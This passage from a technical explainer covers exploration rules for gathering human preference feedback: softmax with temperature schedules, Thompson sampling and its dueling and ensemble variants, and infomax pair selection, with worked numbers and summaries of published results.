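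*Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines random rivals with a decaying ε. For each new prompt, the method chooses among a fixed set of items, such as several language models. As in the contextual version of greedy, an item's score is a weighted sum of numbers that describe the prompt, with separate unknown weights for each item. Raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

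The method has two stages. In the first, at round t, the system shows a completely random pair with probability 1/t^α, where α is between 0 and 1/2. Otherwise it shows the favourite, which is the item with the highest estimated score for the prompt, and a random rival. In the second stage, which Lu and colleagues call exploitation, the system always shows the favourite, still with a random rival. The system refits the weights after every round, using the judgments from both stages.

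Their guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- Prompts are independent draws from the same distribution, and their descriptions are bounded and vary in every direction.
- Each item is the best choice for a reasonable share of varied prompts, much like the diversity condition for contextual greedy.
- The items' weights differ by a bounded amount.
- Near-ties for first place are rare.

Under these assumptions, and with a long enough first stage, average regret per round falls roughly as 1/√T, apart from a logarithmic factor. Total regret, which counts only the favourite, therefore grows roughly as √T. The method also gives confidence intervals for the items' weights, so developers can judge whether a difference between two items is real.

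The required length of the first stage is a serious weakness of the theory. With α at about 0.22, which Lu and colleagues derive as the best value when raters can compare most pairs, the length grows roughly as the eleventh power of the number of items, so doubling the number of items multiplies the length by about 1,900. For five items, the formula gives more than 40 million rounds if its unspecified constant is 1.

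Their experiments used far shorter first stages. In simulations with five or ten items, the first stage took 200 of 500 rounds, and each round collected 20 or 50 judgments on the same pair. With α = 1/4, about 70 of those 200 rounds would use completely random pairs. Lu and colleagues averaged the results over 200 runs and compared the method with four alternatives:

- A version that kept the random pairs throughout estimated the weights most accurately but had much higher regret after round 200.
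- A version that showed the favourite and a random rival from the start did badly on both measures, so random rivals alone did not provide enough exploration.
- An optimistic rule performed about as badly, because its uncertainty bonuses were of similar size for all items.
- The same optimistic rule with an initial exploration stage did better but still fell short of the two-stage method.

The method also did well on both measures in a test that ranked five language models on 100 anatomy questions. The first stage took up 3,000 of the 5,000 rounds. GPT-4o mini ranked first, followed by GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2, then Alpaca and LLaMA-1. GPT-4 made all the comparisons, so the test gives no direct evidence of how the method would perform with human raters.

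## Softmax: favour higher scores by degrees

The softmax rule can choose any option, but an option's probability rises with its current estimate or, for a new candidate, with the reward model's score. Epsilon-greedy ignores these values when it explores. Researchers also call the softmax rule Boltzmann exploration, after a formula from physics.

If option i has score s(i) and the selection temperature is τ, the system shows option i with probability

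exp(s(i)/τ) / [exp(s(1)/τ) + … + exp(s(k)/τ)].

The temperature, τ, sets how large a gap in scores must be for one option to appear much more often than another. An option that trails the leader by τ appears about 37% as often as the leader, one that trails by 2τ about 14% as often, and one that trails by 5τ less than 1% as often. Softmax approaches the greedy rule as τ falls towards zero, because even a tiny gap becomes many times larger than τ. As τ grows, every gap becomes negligible relative to it, and all options approach being shown equally often.

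With the writing assistant's current estimates (0.70, 0.50 and 0.33), the next user sees each style with these probabilities:

| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 65% | 24% | 10% |
| 1 | 40% | 33% | 28% |

At temperature 0.1, B comes up about once in nine showings, compared with once in 30 under epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1. C comes up only about once in 45.

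With a fixed temperature, softmax keeps showing worse options even after the estimates have settled at the true rates. B then leads A by only 0.1, so at temperature 0.1 the system still shows A 26% of the time and C 4%. That loses about 36 likes per 1,000 showings, against 13 for epsilon-greedy. A temperature of 0.05 would cut the loss to 13 as well, but with today's estimates it would show B only 2% of the time, which is less than epsilon-greedy does.

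### Setting the temperature

The right temperature depends on the scale of the scores. If the assistant recorded likes per hundred showings, the estimates would be 70, 50 and 33. At temperature 0.1, A's lead over B would be 200 times the temperature, so the system would in effect be greedy. The developer would have to multiply the temperature by 100 to restore the old behaviour.

The best temperature also depends on how noisy the feedback is. *Algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Kuleshov and Precup, 2014) reports simulations with ten options and 1,000 showings. The options' true averages lay between 0 and 1, but the random variation around them differed between experiments. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the best temperature listed was 0.001, with a total regret of about 4, compared with about 20 for 0.05. With a standard deviation of 1, 0.05 was best, with a regret of 88,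 compared with 113 for 0.001. Noisy feedback makes early averages unreliable, so a low temperature is more likely to make softmax rarely show a good option after a few bad results. Likes and dislikes have a standard deviation of up to 0.5, which is towards the noisy end of this range.

Reward models make the temperature harder to choose. In principle, under the Bradley-Terry formula, a temperature of 1 would show each of two candidates as often as raters would prefer it to the other. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) treats reward-model scores as a ranking on an arbitrary scale, whose relation to quality varies between prompts and changes as the language model improves during training. A temperature that works for one kind of prompt, or early in training, may therefore be wrong for another kind or a few weeks later.

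Developers could divide the scores by their spread within each pool of candidates, but softmax would then favour higher scores as strongly in a pool of nearly identical answers as in one with large differences in quality.

### Scores without track records

The formula doesn't account for how much evidence supports each score. If the three styles had records ten times as long in the same proportions, with 60 likes from 80 showings for A, 10 from 20 for B and 0 from 10 for C, their estimates would be 0.74, 0.50 and 0.08. At temperature 0.2, the system would still show B 22% of the time, compared with 24% on the short record.

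Yet the evidence against B would be much stronger after 20 showings than after two. An option with a true like rate of 0.75 gets at most one like from two showings 44% of the time, but at most ten likes from 20 showings only about 1% of the time. B deserves more trials after two showings because it could easily be as good as A. It probably isn't as good if it has only ten likes after 20, but its estimate is 0.50 in both cases.

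### Why a single cooling schedule fails

Developers often try to get around this by lowering the temperature as feedback accumulates and makes all the estimates more reliable. *Single-partition adaptive Q-learning* (2020), which describes setting the schedule as the main challenge of using softmax, instead starts with a low temperature, raises it when performance stops improving, and resets it after each improvement.

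Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017) showed in *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* why cooling is hard to get right. For two options whose true averages differ by a gap d, they derived two limits on the temperature at showing n.

The first limit is on how slowly the temperature can fall. Even with exact values for both averages, the system would show the worse option with probability 1 / [1 + exp(d/τ)]. For regret to grow only logarithmically, this probability has to shrink roughly as 1/n, so the temperature τ has to fall to about d / ln(d²n). With a gap d of 0.1, that is 0.022 at the 10,000th showing.

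The second limit is on how fast the temperature can fall. In their example, one option always earns exactly half a point, and the other earns a full point slightly more than half the time and otherwise nothing. The second option is better, but it may earn nothing on its first few showings, leaving its average at zero. Its chance of appearing at showing n is then at most exp(−1/(2τ)). If the temperature is 1/(3 ln n), this chance is at most n^(−3/2), and the sum of these chances over all future showings is finite. The better option then has a positive probability of never appearing again, which makes average regret grow linearly. The same happens with any schedule that stays below 1/(2 ln n) from the start.

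The two limits conflict when the gap is small. At the 10,000th showing, the second limit requires a temperature of at least about 0.054, more than twice the 0.022 needed for a gap of 0.1. At that gap, a system that kept the temperature at 1/(2 ln n) would show the worse option 14% of the time at the 10,000th showing and 6% at the 1,000,000th, even with perfect estimates.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues did find a schedule with logarithmic regret. It holds the temperature at 1 for the first 16e × K × ln T / d² showings, where K is the number of options and T the planned total, and then drops it to the first limit. With three options, a gap d of 0.1 and a million showings, the choice is close to uniform for about the first 180,000 showings. With the same options and gap, a run of 10,000 showings would end before the initial phase did, since that phase would last about 120,000.

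The developer would also have to know the gap and the length of the run in advance. According to the paper's abstract, every monotone schedule leads to suboptimal behaviour, but this schedule is monotone too, because its temperature never rises. The proofs support a narrower conclusion, about schedules that developers set without this knowledge. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues judge ordinary softmax to be no better than epsilon-greedy at limiting regret.

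### Scaling the noise to the number of trials

The repair starts from another way to make a softmax draw. The system adds random noise to each score and shows the option with the highest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right) and is multiplied by τ, the system shows each option with exactly its softmax probability.

In this form, the flaw is that every option gets noise of the same size. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues instead multiply an option's noise by C/√N, where N is the number of times the system has shown that option. C reflects how noisy the feedback is and can be 0.5 for likes and dislikes. In the writing assistant, the multiplier is 0.18 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.5 for C. If each option had been shown ten times as often, all three multipliers would be about a third as large. So each option has its own temperature, which falls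 only when raters judge that option.

The repaired rule can be used without knowing the gap or the length of the run. For a given set of options, its regret grows no faster than the square of ln T, which is slightly worse than the best possible rate. Its selection probabilities also no longer have a simple formula, so correcting the estimates later is harder than under epsilon-greedy.

Bian and Jun (2021), in *Maillard Sampling*, revived a repair that keeps such a formula. It comes from a 2013 doctoral thesis by Maillard, whose original proof they could not verify, so they wrote a new one. For likes and dislikes, each option gets the weight

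exp(−2 × N × g²),

where g is the distance between its raw share of likes and the highest share. On the short records, the system would show A, B and C 48%, 37% and 15% of the time. On the long ones it would show A 92% of the time, B 8% and C almost never. Bian and Jun prove that regret grows logarithmically in the long run, at the best rate possible when the system knows only a bound on the noise. They recommend the rule to practitioners as a replacement for softmax.

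Both repairs need a count of how many times each option has been tried, so they work for a fixed set of options but not for newly generated candidates scored by an ordinary reward model.

### Where softmax works well

Ordinary softmax needs no counts, so it works with any reward model that returns a score. It also shows options with close estimates about equally often. If two options have estimates of 0.70 and 0.69, softmax at temperature 0.1 shows them in a ratio of 52 to 48, while epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 shows them 95 to 5, even though the difference may be chance. Showing both loses little because they are probably of similar quality. At that temperature, an option that trails by a full point appears only once for every 22,000 times the leader does.

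Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, study a method for long lists of options that tries every option once and then uses softmax with a falling temperature. They prove the same limit on the growth of its average regret as for greedy with many options, again provided that near-perfect options are reasonably common. Under that condition, when softmax passes over the highest-scoring option, it usually picks another that is almost as good.

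In the simulations, softmax clearly beat greedy when there were few options. With 20 options and 50,000 showings, greedy lost 1,056 likes on average and softmax 604, though Thompson sampling lost only 102. With roughly 50 options or more, greedy and softmax performed about equally in the runs of both 5,000 and 50,000 showings. This is partly because the temperature schedule ends at 1 divided by twice the number of options. With 400 options, the final temperature is about 0.001, which makes softmax nearly greedy.

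With very long lists, trying every option at the start becomes the main source of lost likes. Overman and Bayati therefore tested a version that skips this step and starts from a prior guess about each option. With 2,000 options, 50,000 showings and quite inaccurate guesses, this version lost 174 likes, while the original lost roughly 2,000. A reward model can provide similar starting guesses, since it can score a candidate before anyone has seen it. But the comparison is loose, because the theorem and simulations cover fixed options with separate records and no prompts.

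### Drawing pairs of responses

Dwaracherla and colleagues used softmax to choose pairs of responses from a language model. The language model writes N responses to a prompt, and the reward model scores them. The system gives each response the weight exp(score/τ) and draws one at random with probability proportional to its weight. It then draws a second the same way from the remaining responses.

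Removing the first response before drawing the second prevents the rater from comparing a response with itself. It also gives lower-scored options more exposure than single showings would. If the writing assistant drew pairs of styles at temperature 0.2, A and B would meet in 66% of comparisons, A and C in 27%, and B and C in 6%. B would appear in nearly three-quarters of comparisons, compared with 24% of single showings.

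The choice of temperature depends on the size of the pool. Suppose one response scores 2 points higher than the others, which are tied. At temperature 1, the first draw picks it 79% of the time from a pool of three but only 7% of the time from a pool of 100, because the 99 weaker responses together outweigh it. A developer who enlarges the pool will usually have to lower the temperature to keep the same preference for the best responses.

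Dwaracherla and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 1,000 with pools of 100, and small ones worked best. They also describe a version with two temperatures, one for each response. When the first is near zero and the second is very high, this version pairs the top-scored response with a random one, as described under epsilon-greedy. They tested versions that always included the top-scored response and varied only the second temperature, and the best of these did about as well as ordinary softmax.

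For one prompt in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment, the simulated rater preferred one of two responses 57.5% of the time, but the reward model trained with softmax selection still favoured the other after 40,000 judgments. They attribute this error to the lack of uncertainty estimates to guide selection. A single example with such a narrow preference can't show how common these errors are.

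At very high temperatures, all the weights become equal, so the system draws two of the N responses at random. Since the language model wrote all N independently, this is equivalent to having it write just two and showing both, apart from the rule against identical pairs. Softmax at this limit is therefore the passive exploration that Dwaracherla and colleagues described as standard practice. In their tests, softmax at very high temperatures performed about as well as passive exploration.

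Some systems still show raters random pairs even when they have up-to-date scores. In the ordinary online RLHF that Asghari and colleagues used as a comparison, the language model writes sixteen responses and the rater sees two chosen at random. The system uses scores to train the language model, by contrasting the highest-scored and lowest-scored of the sixteen, but not to choose the rater's pair.

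## Thompson sampling: show each option as often as it may be the best

Thompson sampling uses each option's posterior, the probability distribution over its true like rate given the feedback so far. For each showing, the system draws one like rate from each posterior and shows the option with the highest draw. An option with a short, poor record can still produce a high draw, so the system keeps trying it until a longer poor record makes high draws rare.

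### The Beta version step by step

With likes and dislikes, two numbers are enough to describe a posterior. The Beta(a, b) distribution gives each like rate x between 0 and 1 a density proportional to

x^(a−1) × (1 − x)^(b−1).

Its mean is a / (a + b), and it becomes narrower as a + b grows. The rule runs as follows:

1. Every option starts at Beta(1, 1), which makes all like rates equally plausible.
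2. For each showing, the system draws one random value from every option's distribution.
3. The rater sees the option with the highest value.
4. A like adds 1 to that option's first number, and a dislike adds 1 to its second. The other options keep their numbers.

The last step follows from Bayes' rule. An option with like rate x gets a like with probability x, so a like multiplies the density by x and raises the first exponent by 1. A dislike multiplies the density by 1 − x and raises the second exponent by 1.

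In the writing assistant, A has six likes and two dislikes, so its posterior is Beta(7, 3). B's is Beta(2, 2) and C's is Beta(1, 2). Their means match the earlier estimates of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.33, but the distributions for B and C are much wider than A's. If the draws are 0.64 for A, 0.71 for B and 0.22 for C, the next user sees B.

The system draws a plausible like rate for each option. Russo and colleagues warn that this is commonly misread as drawing a simulated like or dislike. An option with a like rate of 0.6 would then produce a simulated dislike 40% of the time even after a million judgments, so the choices would never settle on one option.

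### The chance that each option appears

A appears if its draw is some value x and the draws for B and C are both below x. Adding this up over all values of x gives

P(A) = ∫ f_A(x) × F_B(x) × F_C(x) dx, for x from 0 to 1.

Here f_A is the density of A's posterior, and F_B(x) and F_C(x) are the chances that the draws for B and C, respectively, are below x. For the current records, f_A(x) = 252x⁶(1 − x)², F_B(x) = 3x² − 2x³ and F_C(x) = 2x − x². The integral of their product from 0 to 1 is 0.697. The same calculation for B and C completes the table.

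| Option | Posterior | Mean | Chance of appearing next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Beta(7, 3) | 0.70 | 69.7% |
| B | Beta(2, 2) | 0.50 | 21.7% |
| C | Beta(1, 2) | 0.33 | 8.6% |

Given the feedback so far and the uniform starting point, these are also the probabilities that each style is the best of the three. The system can choose a style without computing the integral, because taking the highest of three random draws produces the same chances. Analysts who later correct the data for uneven exposure need either the integral or a simulation to find these probabilities.

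According to the current estimates, the next user would like the answer with probability 0.70 if the system showed A, but only 0.63 with Thompson sampling. With the true rates, which the system doesn't know, these probabilities are 0.600 and 0.605. Thompson sampling is already slightly ahead because B is in fact better than A.

Each judgment immediately changes each option's chance of being shown. Suppose the next user sees B. B's chance rises from 21.7% to 33% if the user likes it and falls to 10.5% if the user dislikes it.

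### Exploration that fades by itself

If each option had ten times as many judgments in the same proportions, the posteriors would be Beta(61, 21) for A, Beta(11, 11) for B and Beta(1, 11) for C. B's chance of appearing would fall to about 2%, and C's to less than two in a million. Softmax at temperature 0.2 would still show B 22% of the time. The posteriors narrow as judgments come in, so developers don't have to lower a setting to get this effect.

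The rule also uses its trials where they can change the decision. Russo and colleagues give an example with two options that were each shown a thousand times and liked 600 and 400 times, and a third that was liked twice in five showings. Thompson sampling picks the first about 82% of the time, the second about 0% and the third about 18%. The second and third have almost the same share of likes, but of these two, only the third could still turn out to be the best option.

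Thompson sampling shows an option less often after an unlucky start but doesn't rule it out. Suppose A's posterior has narrowed to a point at 0.6, and ignore C. A draw from B's posterior, Beta(2, 2), has a 35% chance of exceeding 0.6. If B had been disliked in all of its first five showings, its posterior would be Beta(1, 6), and a draw would exceed 0.6 with probability 0.4⁶. Thompson sampling would then show B about once in 240 showings, whereas the greedy rule would never show it again.

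Exploring less over time is a problem when people's tastes change, because a narrow posterior around an outdated like rate takes a long time to move. Russo and colleagues describe two simple remedies, which are to ignore all judgments older than a fixed number of rounds or to let every record decay. With decay, each round moves each option's two numbers a small fraction of the way back towards their starting values. At a rate of 1% per round, even an option shown every round never accumulates more than about a hundred judgments' worth of evidence, and an option that nobody has seen for a while drifts back towards Beta(1, 1) and gets new trials. In their simulation with drifting like rates, ordinary Thompson sampling became less effective over time, while the version with decay stayed reasonably effective.

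### From 1933 to the proofs of 2012

Thompson (1933), in *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, developed methods for comparing treatments from small samples, so that early results could guide further research. Russo and colleagues report that academics largely ignored the idea for decades, although several reinvented it. Interest grew after experiments around 2010 showed that it worked well. At that point, the strongest proven result was that its average regret per showing eventually falls to zero.

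Thompson sampling is difficult to analyze because its draws are random. If the best option has a short record, the system may draw low values for it many times in a row and keep showing a worse one, whereas an optimistic rule's bonus ensures that an option with few trials returns before long. A proof for Thompson sampling therefore has to bound how long these waits last.

*Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) did this and obtained the first logarithmic bound on the rule's regret. For two options, the paper treats the wait between two showings of the better one as a series of independent attempts, each of which succeeds when the better option's draw exceeds the other option's true rate. With more options, the bound is loose. It grows as ln T times the square of the sum of 1/d², where d is the gap between an inferior option and the best.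 For the writing assistant, the squared sum is about 12,000, which is then multiplied by an unspecified constant.

Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, closed the distance to the theoretical minimum of Lai and Robbins. For likes and dislikes and a uniform starting point, they proved that regret is at most

(1 + ε) × (ln T + ln ln T) × [sum of d / K(m_i, m) over the inferior options] + C.

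Here ε is any positive number (unrelated to the setting in epsilon-greedy), m_i and m are the true like rates of the inferior option and the best one, K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them, and C doesn't depend on T. As T grows, the ratio of this bound to the minimum approaches 1 + ε, and ε can be arbitrarily small. In the writing assistant the sum is about 6, so the leading term is about 83 likes over a million showings, compared with roughly 13,000 for epsilon-greedy at a fixed ε of 0.1.

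Later that year, Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, reached the same rate with a simpler argument. They pick a threshold between the true rates of an inferior option and the best one. Let p be the chance that the best option's draw exceeds this threshold. When the inferior option's draw is below the threshold, that option is at most (1 − p)/p times as likely to be shown as the best one. As the best option is shown more often, its posterior narrows, p approaches 1, and (1 − p)/p shrinks exponentially.

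Logarithmic bounds become useless when two options are nearly equal, because telling them apart takes so many trials, even though confusing them adds little regret. Agrawal and Goyal used the same method to prove a bound that doesn't depend on the gaps between options. Regret over T showings of K options is at most of order √(K × T × ln T), and no rule can guarantee better than order √(K × T).

These guarantees assume that the list of options and their like rates don't change. In a short run, the constant C can be larger than the logarithmic term. Bayati and colleagues found that the greedy rule can do better when there are very many options.

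### A test on advertising data

Chapelle and Li (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, tested greedy, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling on the same advertising problem. About 13,000 page visits arrived each hour, and for each visit the system chose from an average of 1,364 eligible ads. The visits and ads were real, but Chapelle and Li simulated the clicks.

Chapelle and Li predicted clicks from features of the user, page and ad, because with so many ads, a separate Beta posterior for each would narrow too slowly. They gave each feature a weight and approximated the weight's posterior with a bell curve. Thompson sampling drew a random value for every weight and showed the ad with the highest predicted click rate under those values. All the rules used this prediction model and updated it once an hour. The table gives their regret in click rate over four days.

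| Rule | Settings tried | Regret (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | Posterior width × 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 4.45, 3.72, 3.81 |
| Optimistic rule | Bonus × 0.5, 1, 2 | 4.99, 4.22, 4.14 |
| Epsilon-greedy | ε = 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 | 5.05, 4.98, 5.22 |
| Greedy | None | 5.00 |
| Random ads | None | 31.95 |

Standard Thompson sampling had about a quarter less regret than greedy. Epsilon-greedy barely improved on greedy, and the last row helps explain why. At ε = 0.01, one showing in a hundred was random and lost about 32 points, which adds roughly 0.3 to the average regret. Without those showings, the regret would have been about 4.7, so the random ads improved the system's other choices but lost as much as they gained. Greedy did well for a rule that never explores, probably because the best-looking ad changed from one visit to the next.

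Halving the width of the posterior slightly improved on the standard rule. In Chapelle and Li's simulations with ten fixed options, narrower posteriors also often lowered regret in runs of moderate length, but outcomes varied more, and some runs had very large regret. A narrower posterior brings Thompson sampling closer to greedy, so some of the risk of lock-in returns.

The advertising test favours rules that rely on uncertainty estimates, because its simulated clicks followed the same type of formula as the prediction model. The model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true click rate 95.1% of the time. With generated text, there is no guarantee that the reward model has the right form.

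### Late and batched feedback

In many systems, judgments arrive in batches and the estimates stay the same between them, so a greedy system shows the same option until the next batch. If the writing assistant had to choose what to show 32 times before receiving any reactions, greedy would show A every time. Thompson sampling makes a new draw for each showing, so on average it would show A 22 times, B seven times and C three times.

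Chapelle and Li measured the effect of delayed feedback by simulating a million showings of ten items, with new items replacing some along the way. Thompson sampling's regret was 9,105 with immediate feedback, 9,451 when feedback came every 32 showings, and 59,256 when it came every thousand. The optimistic rule's regret under the same delays was 24,145, 28,148 and 226,220. That rule has no random element, so if it makes a poor choice at the start of a batch, it repeats that choice until the batch ends.

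They saw a similar pattern with real clicks on the Yahoo front page, where the system recommended one of about 20 news articles to each visitor. They tested the rules on 34 million past visits in which Yahoo had picked the article at random. The optimistic rule worked well when updates came every ten minutes, but did considerably worse as the delay grew. With a one-hour delay, Thompson sampling was significantly better than the other rules. Epsilon-greedy and softmax also vary their choices within a batch, so robustness to delay isn't unique to Thompson sampling.

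### A wrong starting point

Beta(1, 1) is an assumption, known as the prior, and it can be a poor one. Russo and colleagues simulated three ads whose typical click rates were around 2%, 1% and 0.5%. A system that started from suitable priors had less regret than one that started from Beta(1, 1), which had to learn that high click rates were implausible. This kind of error is mild because Beta(1, 1) counts as only two imaginary judgments. In a simulation by Chapelle and Li with one option at 10% and nine at 8%, Thompson sampling with Beta(1, 1) still beat the optimistic rule.

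A confident but mistaken prior does far more damage. Suppose the developers expected users to dislike style B and started it at Beta(2, 18), equivalent to adding one like and 17 dislikes to the uniform prior. After the one like and one dislike it actually received, B would be at Beta(3, 19). If A's posterior had settled at 0.6, B would draw a higher value only about once in 450,000 showings, so the system would in practice be locked in to A, even though B's probability of being shown never reaches zero.

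*On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (2015) relates regret to p, the probability that the prior gives to the true description of the options. With a poor prior, regret is proportional to √(1/p), so a developer who gives the true description a probability of 1% instead of 4% can expect about twice the regret. With a good prior, regret is proportional to √(1 − p), so it shrinks as p approaches 1. Simulations with two options and two or five possible descriptions, averaged over 2,000 runs of 10,000 showings, agreed with both formulas. A weak prior is therefore safer when there is little past data.

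### Star ratings

The Beta posterior uses counts of likes and dislikes, but some raters give stars. In their first paper, Agrawal and Goyal proposed rescaling each rating to a number between 0 and 1, then recording a like with that probability and a dislike otherwise. On a five-star scale, where one star becomes 0 and five become 1, a four-star rating has a 75% chance of counting as a like. The conversion preserves the average rating in expectation, so the regret guarantees carry over, but its randomness adds noise that wasn't in the ratings.

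A Dirichlet distribution handles star ratings without the coin flip. It extends the Beta distribution from two possible outcomes to several, with one count per star level. Each rating adds 1 to the count for its level. To choose, the system draws a probability for each star level from each option's distribution, calculates the average rating these probabilities imply, and shows the option with the highest average. *Decision-Making Under Complete Uncertainty* (2025) uses this method as a benchmark for other rules in a one-time choice of a product from existing reviews.

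The Dirichlet method can be much more precise than the coin method. After twenty three-star ratings in a row, the coin method typically ends up near Beta(11, 11), with a standard deviation of 0.10 on the rescaled range. A Dirichlet distribution that started with a count of 1 at every level has a standard deviation of 0.03. Both methods treat the step from one star to two as equal to the step from four to five, which raters may not do.

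### Pairs: double Thompson sampling

When raters compare two options, the feedback concerns the pair. Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, keep a Beta posterior for every pair, which describes the chance that raters prefer one option to the other. Each round has two separate sets of draws:

1. The system draws a value for every pair. The first option is the one that wins the most of these simulated contests, with ties broken at random.
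2. The system draws new values for the chance that each other option beats the first. The first option's chance against itself is fixed at exactly one half.
3. The second option is the one with the highest value.
4. The rater chooses, and the system updates the posterior for that pair.

Suppose A wins the most simulated contests. If the sampled probability of beating A is then 0.52 for B and 0.30 for C, the rater compares A with B. If B's probability had been 0.47, no rival would have exceeded one half, and A would have been paired with itself.

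Comparing an option with itself gives the system no information, but Wu and Liu deliberately allow it because their regret counts both members of the pair. When there is a single winner, pairing it with itself is the only choice without regret once learning is over. The system could also settle on an inferior option paired with itself. The second set of draws guards against this, because a better option with few comparisons will often get a draw above one half.

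Wu and Liu also use confidence limits to exclude some options. An option can't be first if it is unlikely to be the overall winner, and can't be second if it almost certainly beats the first, since the result would add little information. Without these exclusions, the system could keep choosing an option that beats most rivals easily but narrowly loses to the true winner. In their experiments, the exclusion of unlikely winners seldom applied.

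The method doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model or a consistent ranking, because it looks for the option that beats the most others, and such an option exists even when preferences are circular. Regret over T rounds with K options is at most of order K² × log T. When one option beats all the others, the bound improves to K × log T + K² × log log T. The K² comes from the number of pairs, which is 3 for three styles but 4,950 for a hundred prompt templates.

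Wu and Liu tested double Thompson sampling on a Microsoft collection of search results, averaging over 500 runs. The options were five ways of ranking web pages. When one option beat all the others, the method had much lower regret than the existing algorithms. When three options tied for the most wins, the basic version did worse than one competitor because it kept exploring all three. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey, attributes this to random tie-breaking, which makes regret grow with the number of winners. Wu and Liu's improved version breaks ties by estimated regret, and it beat that competitor. Its regret also varied much less between runs, by about 13% of the average compared with almost 200% for the competitor.

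### When both draws pick the same option

A system that collects preference data for training usually needs two different answers in every comparison. Dwaracherla and colleagues adapted double Thompson sampling for this purpose. If the second draw picks the same answer as the first, the system draws again, up to 30 times. If it still has no different answer, it picks one at random.

On the current records, two independent draws from the like-rate posteriors for the three styles would pick the same style 54% of the time. Repeating the second draw until it differs from the first would make 69% of comparisons between A and B, 26% between A and C, and 4% between B and C. Softmax at temperature 0.2 gives similar shares.

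On the longer records, the fallback changes the result considerably. A wins almost every draw, so about 60% of the time all 30 redraws would also pick A, and the rival would be chosen at random. C would appear in about 30% of comparisons, although it has almost no chance of being the best. When there is a firm favourite, requiring two different options turns the method into pairing that favourite with a random rival. A chatbot that only needs to give a good answer could instead show a single answer whenever the draws agree.

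### Ensembles in place of Beta posteriors

A new candidate has no past judgments, so the system has no Beta posterior to draw from, but it can draw a plausible reward model instead. Computing an exact posterior over a neural network's parameters is infeasible, so Dwaracherla and colleagues approximated one with an ensemble of ten small networks, or heads. Each head takes Gemini Nano's representation of the prompt and answer and produces its own score.

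The choice of a pair then works as follows:

1. The language model writes 100 answers.
2. The system picks one of the ten heads at random, and the answer with that head's highest score becomes the first of the pair.
3. The system picks a head at random again, and that head's favourite becomes the second. If it is the same answer, the redraw rule applies.

An answer's chance of coming first is therefore the share of heads that rank it highest. The heads replace the random draws from Beta distributions.

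This works only if the heads disagree where evidence is scarce and agree where it is plentiful. Each head starts from different random parameters, which act as the prior, and training penalises it for moving away from them. The data outweigh this penalty on kinds of answer that raters have often judged, so the heads converge there but keep more of their initial differences on unfamiliar kinds.

Russo and colleagues describe another way to keep the models in an ensemble different. Each model counts each judgment a random number of times, one on average, ignoring about 37% of the judgments and counting some twice or more. This changes the fitted model a lot where there are few judgments and very little where there are many. They caution that the approximation can become skewed because the models help to choose the data that later train them.

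One advantage of an ensemble over separate Beta posteriors is that a single judgment can change the system's uncertainty about many candidates, because every head scores all of them.

The main weakness is that ten heads can represent only multiples of 10%, so an answer with a 1% chance of being the best will usually not be ranked first by any head. If ten heads were perfect draws from the posteriors of the three writing styles, there would be a 41% chance that none of them ranked C first. C could then appear only through the random fallback until further training changed a head's ranking. More heads give finer probabilities, but each one adds computation to training and scoring. Ten were enough for double Thompson sampling to outperform the other rules that Dwaracherla and colleagues tried with their simulated rater.

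## The rival view: choose options for what the answer teaches

The four rules all favour options that look good or might be the best. There is no obvious reason to do this when a system only collects training data. Its developers care about the final model, so simple regret is the relevant measure, and a paid annotator doesn't need the answers to be useful. On this view, the system should show the options it would learn the most from, even if raters dislike all of them.

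Changing a single setting can switch an algorithm from keeping regret low to pure exploration. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe an algorithm that draws random weights for its scoring function in each round, finds the behaviour that scores best under those weights, and has a rater compare it with the previous round's behaviour. They centre the draws on the current estimate to keep regret low, as in Thompson sampling, and on zero for pure exploration. When centred on zero, the draws still vary most where evidence is scarce, but they no longer favour behaviour that raters have liked so far.

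### Infomax

Infomax asks about the pair of candidates whose outcome the reward model is most uncertain about. It needs an ensemble, and in the version that Dwaracherla and colleagues tested, it works as follows:

1. The language model writes 100 answers.
2. The system makes 30 random draws from the ensemble's ten heads, so some heads come up several times.
3. For every pair of answers, the scores from each drawn head give a probability that a rater would prefer the first answer, by the Bradley-Terry formula.
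4. The system computes the variance of these probabilities for each pair.
5. The rater sees the pair with the greatest variance.

Asghari and colleagues used the same method with 16 answers and 100 heads.

For example, suppose three heads have scored four answers to the same prompt:

| Answer | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Q | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| R | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
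| S | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The heads estimate the chance that a rater prefers P to Q at 0.52, 0.52 and 0.48, which gives a variance of 0.0008. For R against S, their estimates are 0.88, 0.18 and 0.50, and the variance is 0.12, almost 150 times as large. None of the other four pairs has a variance above 0.03, so infomax selects R and S for the rater to compare.

P and Q are both strong answers, and the model has little uncertainty about either. All three heads predict that a contest between them would be close to even, so the system would learn little from the result. Entropy sampling, a simpler rule, ignores whether the heads agree. It uses one predicted probability per pair and picks the pair whose probability is closest to one half. If that prediction were the average of the three heads, it would pick P and Q.

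Asghari and colleagues give a real example from a prompt that asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the most variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", where the rater's choice would show which label is right.

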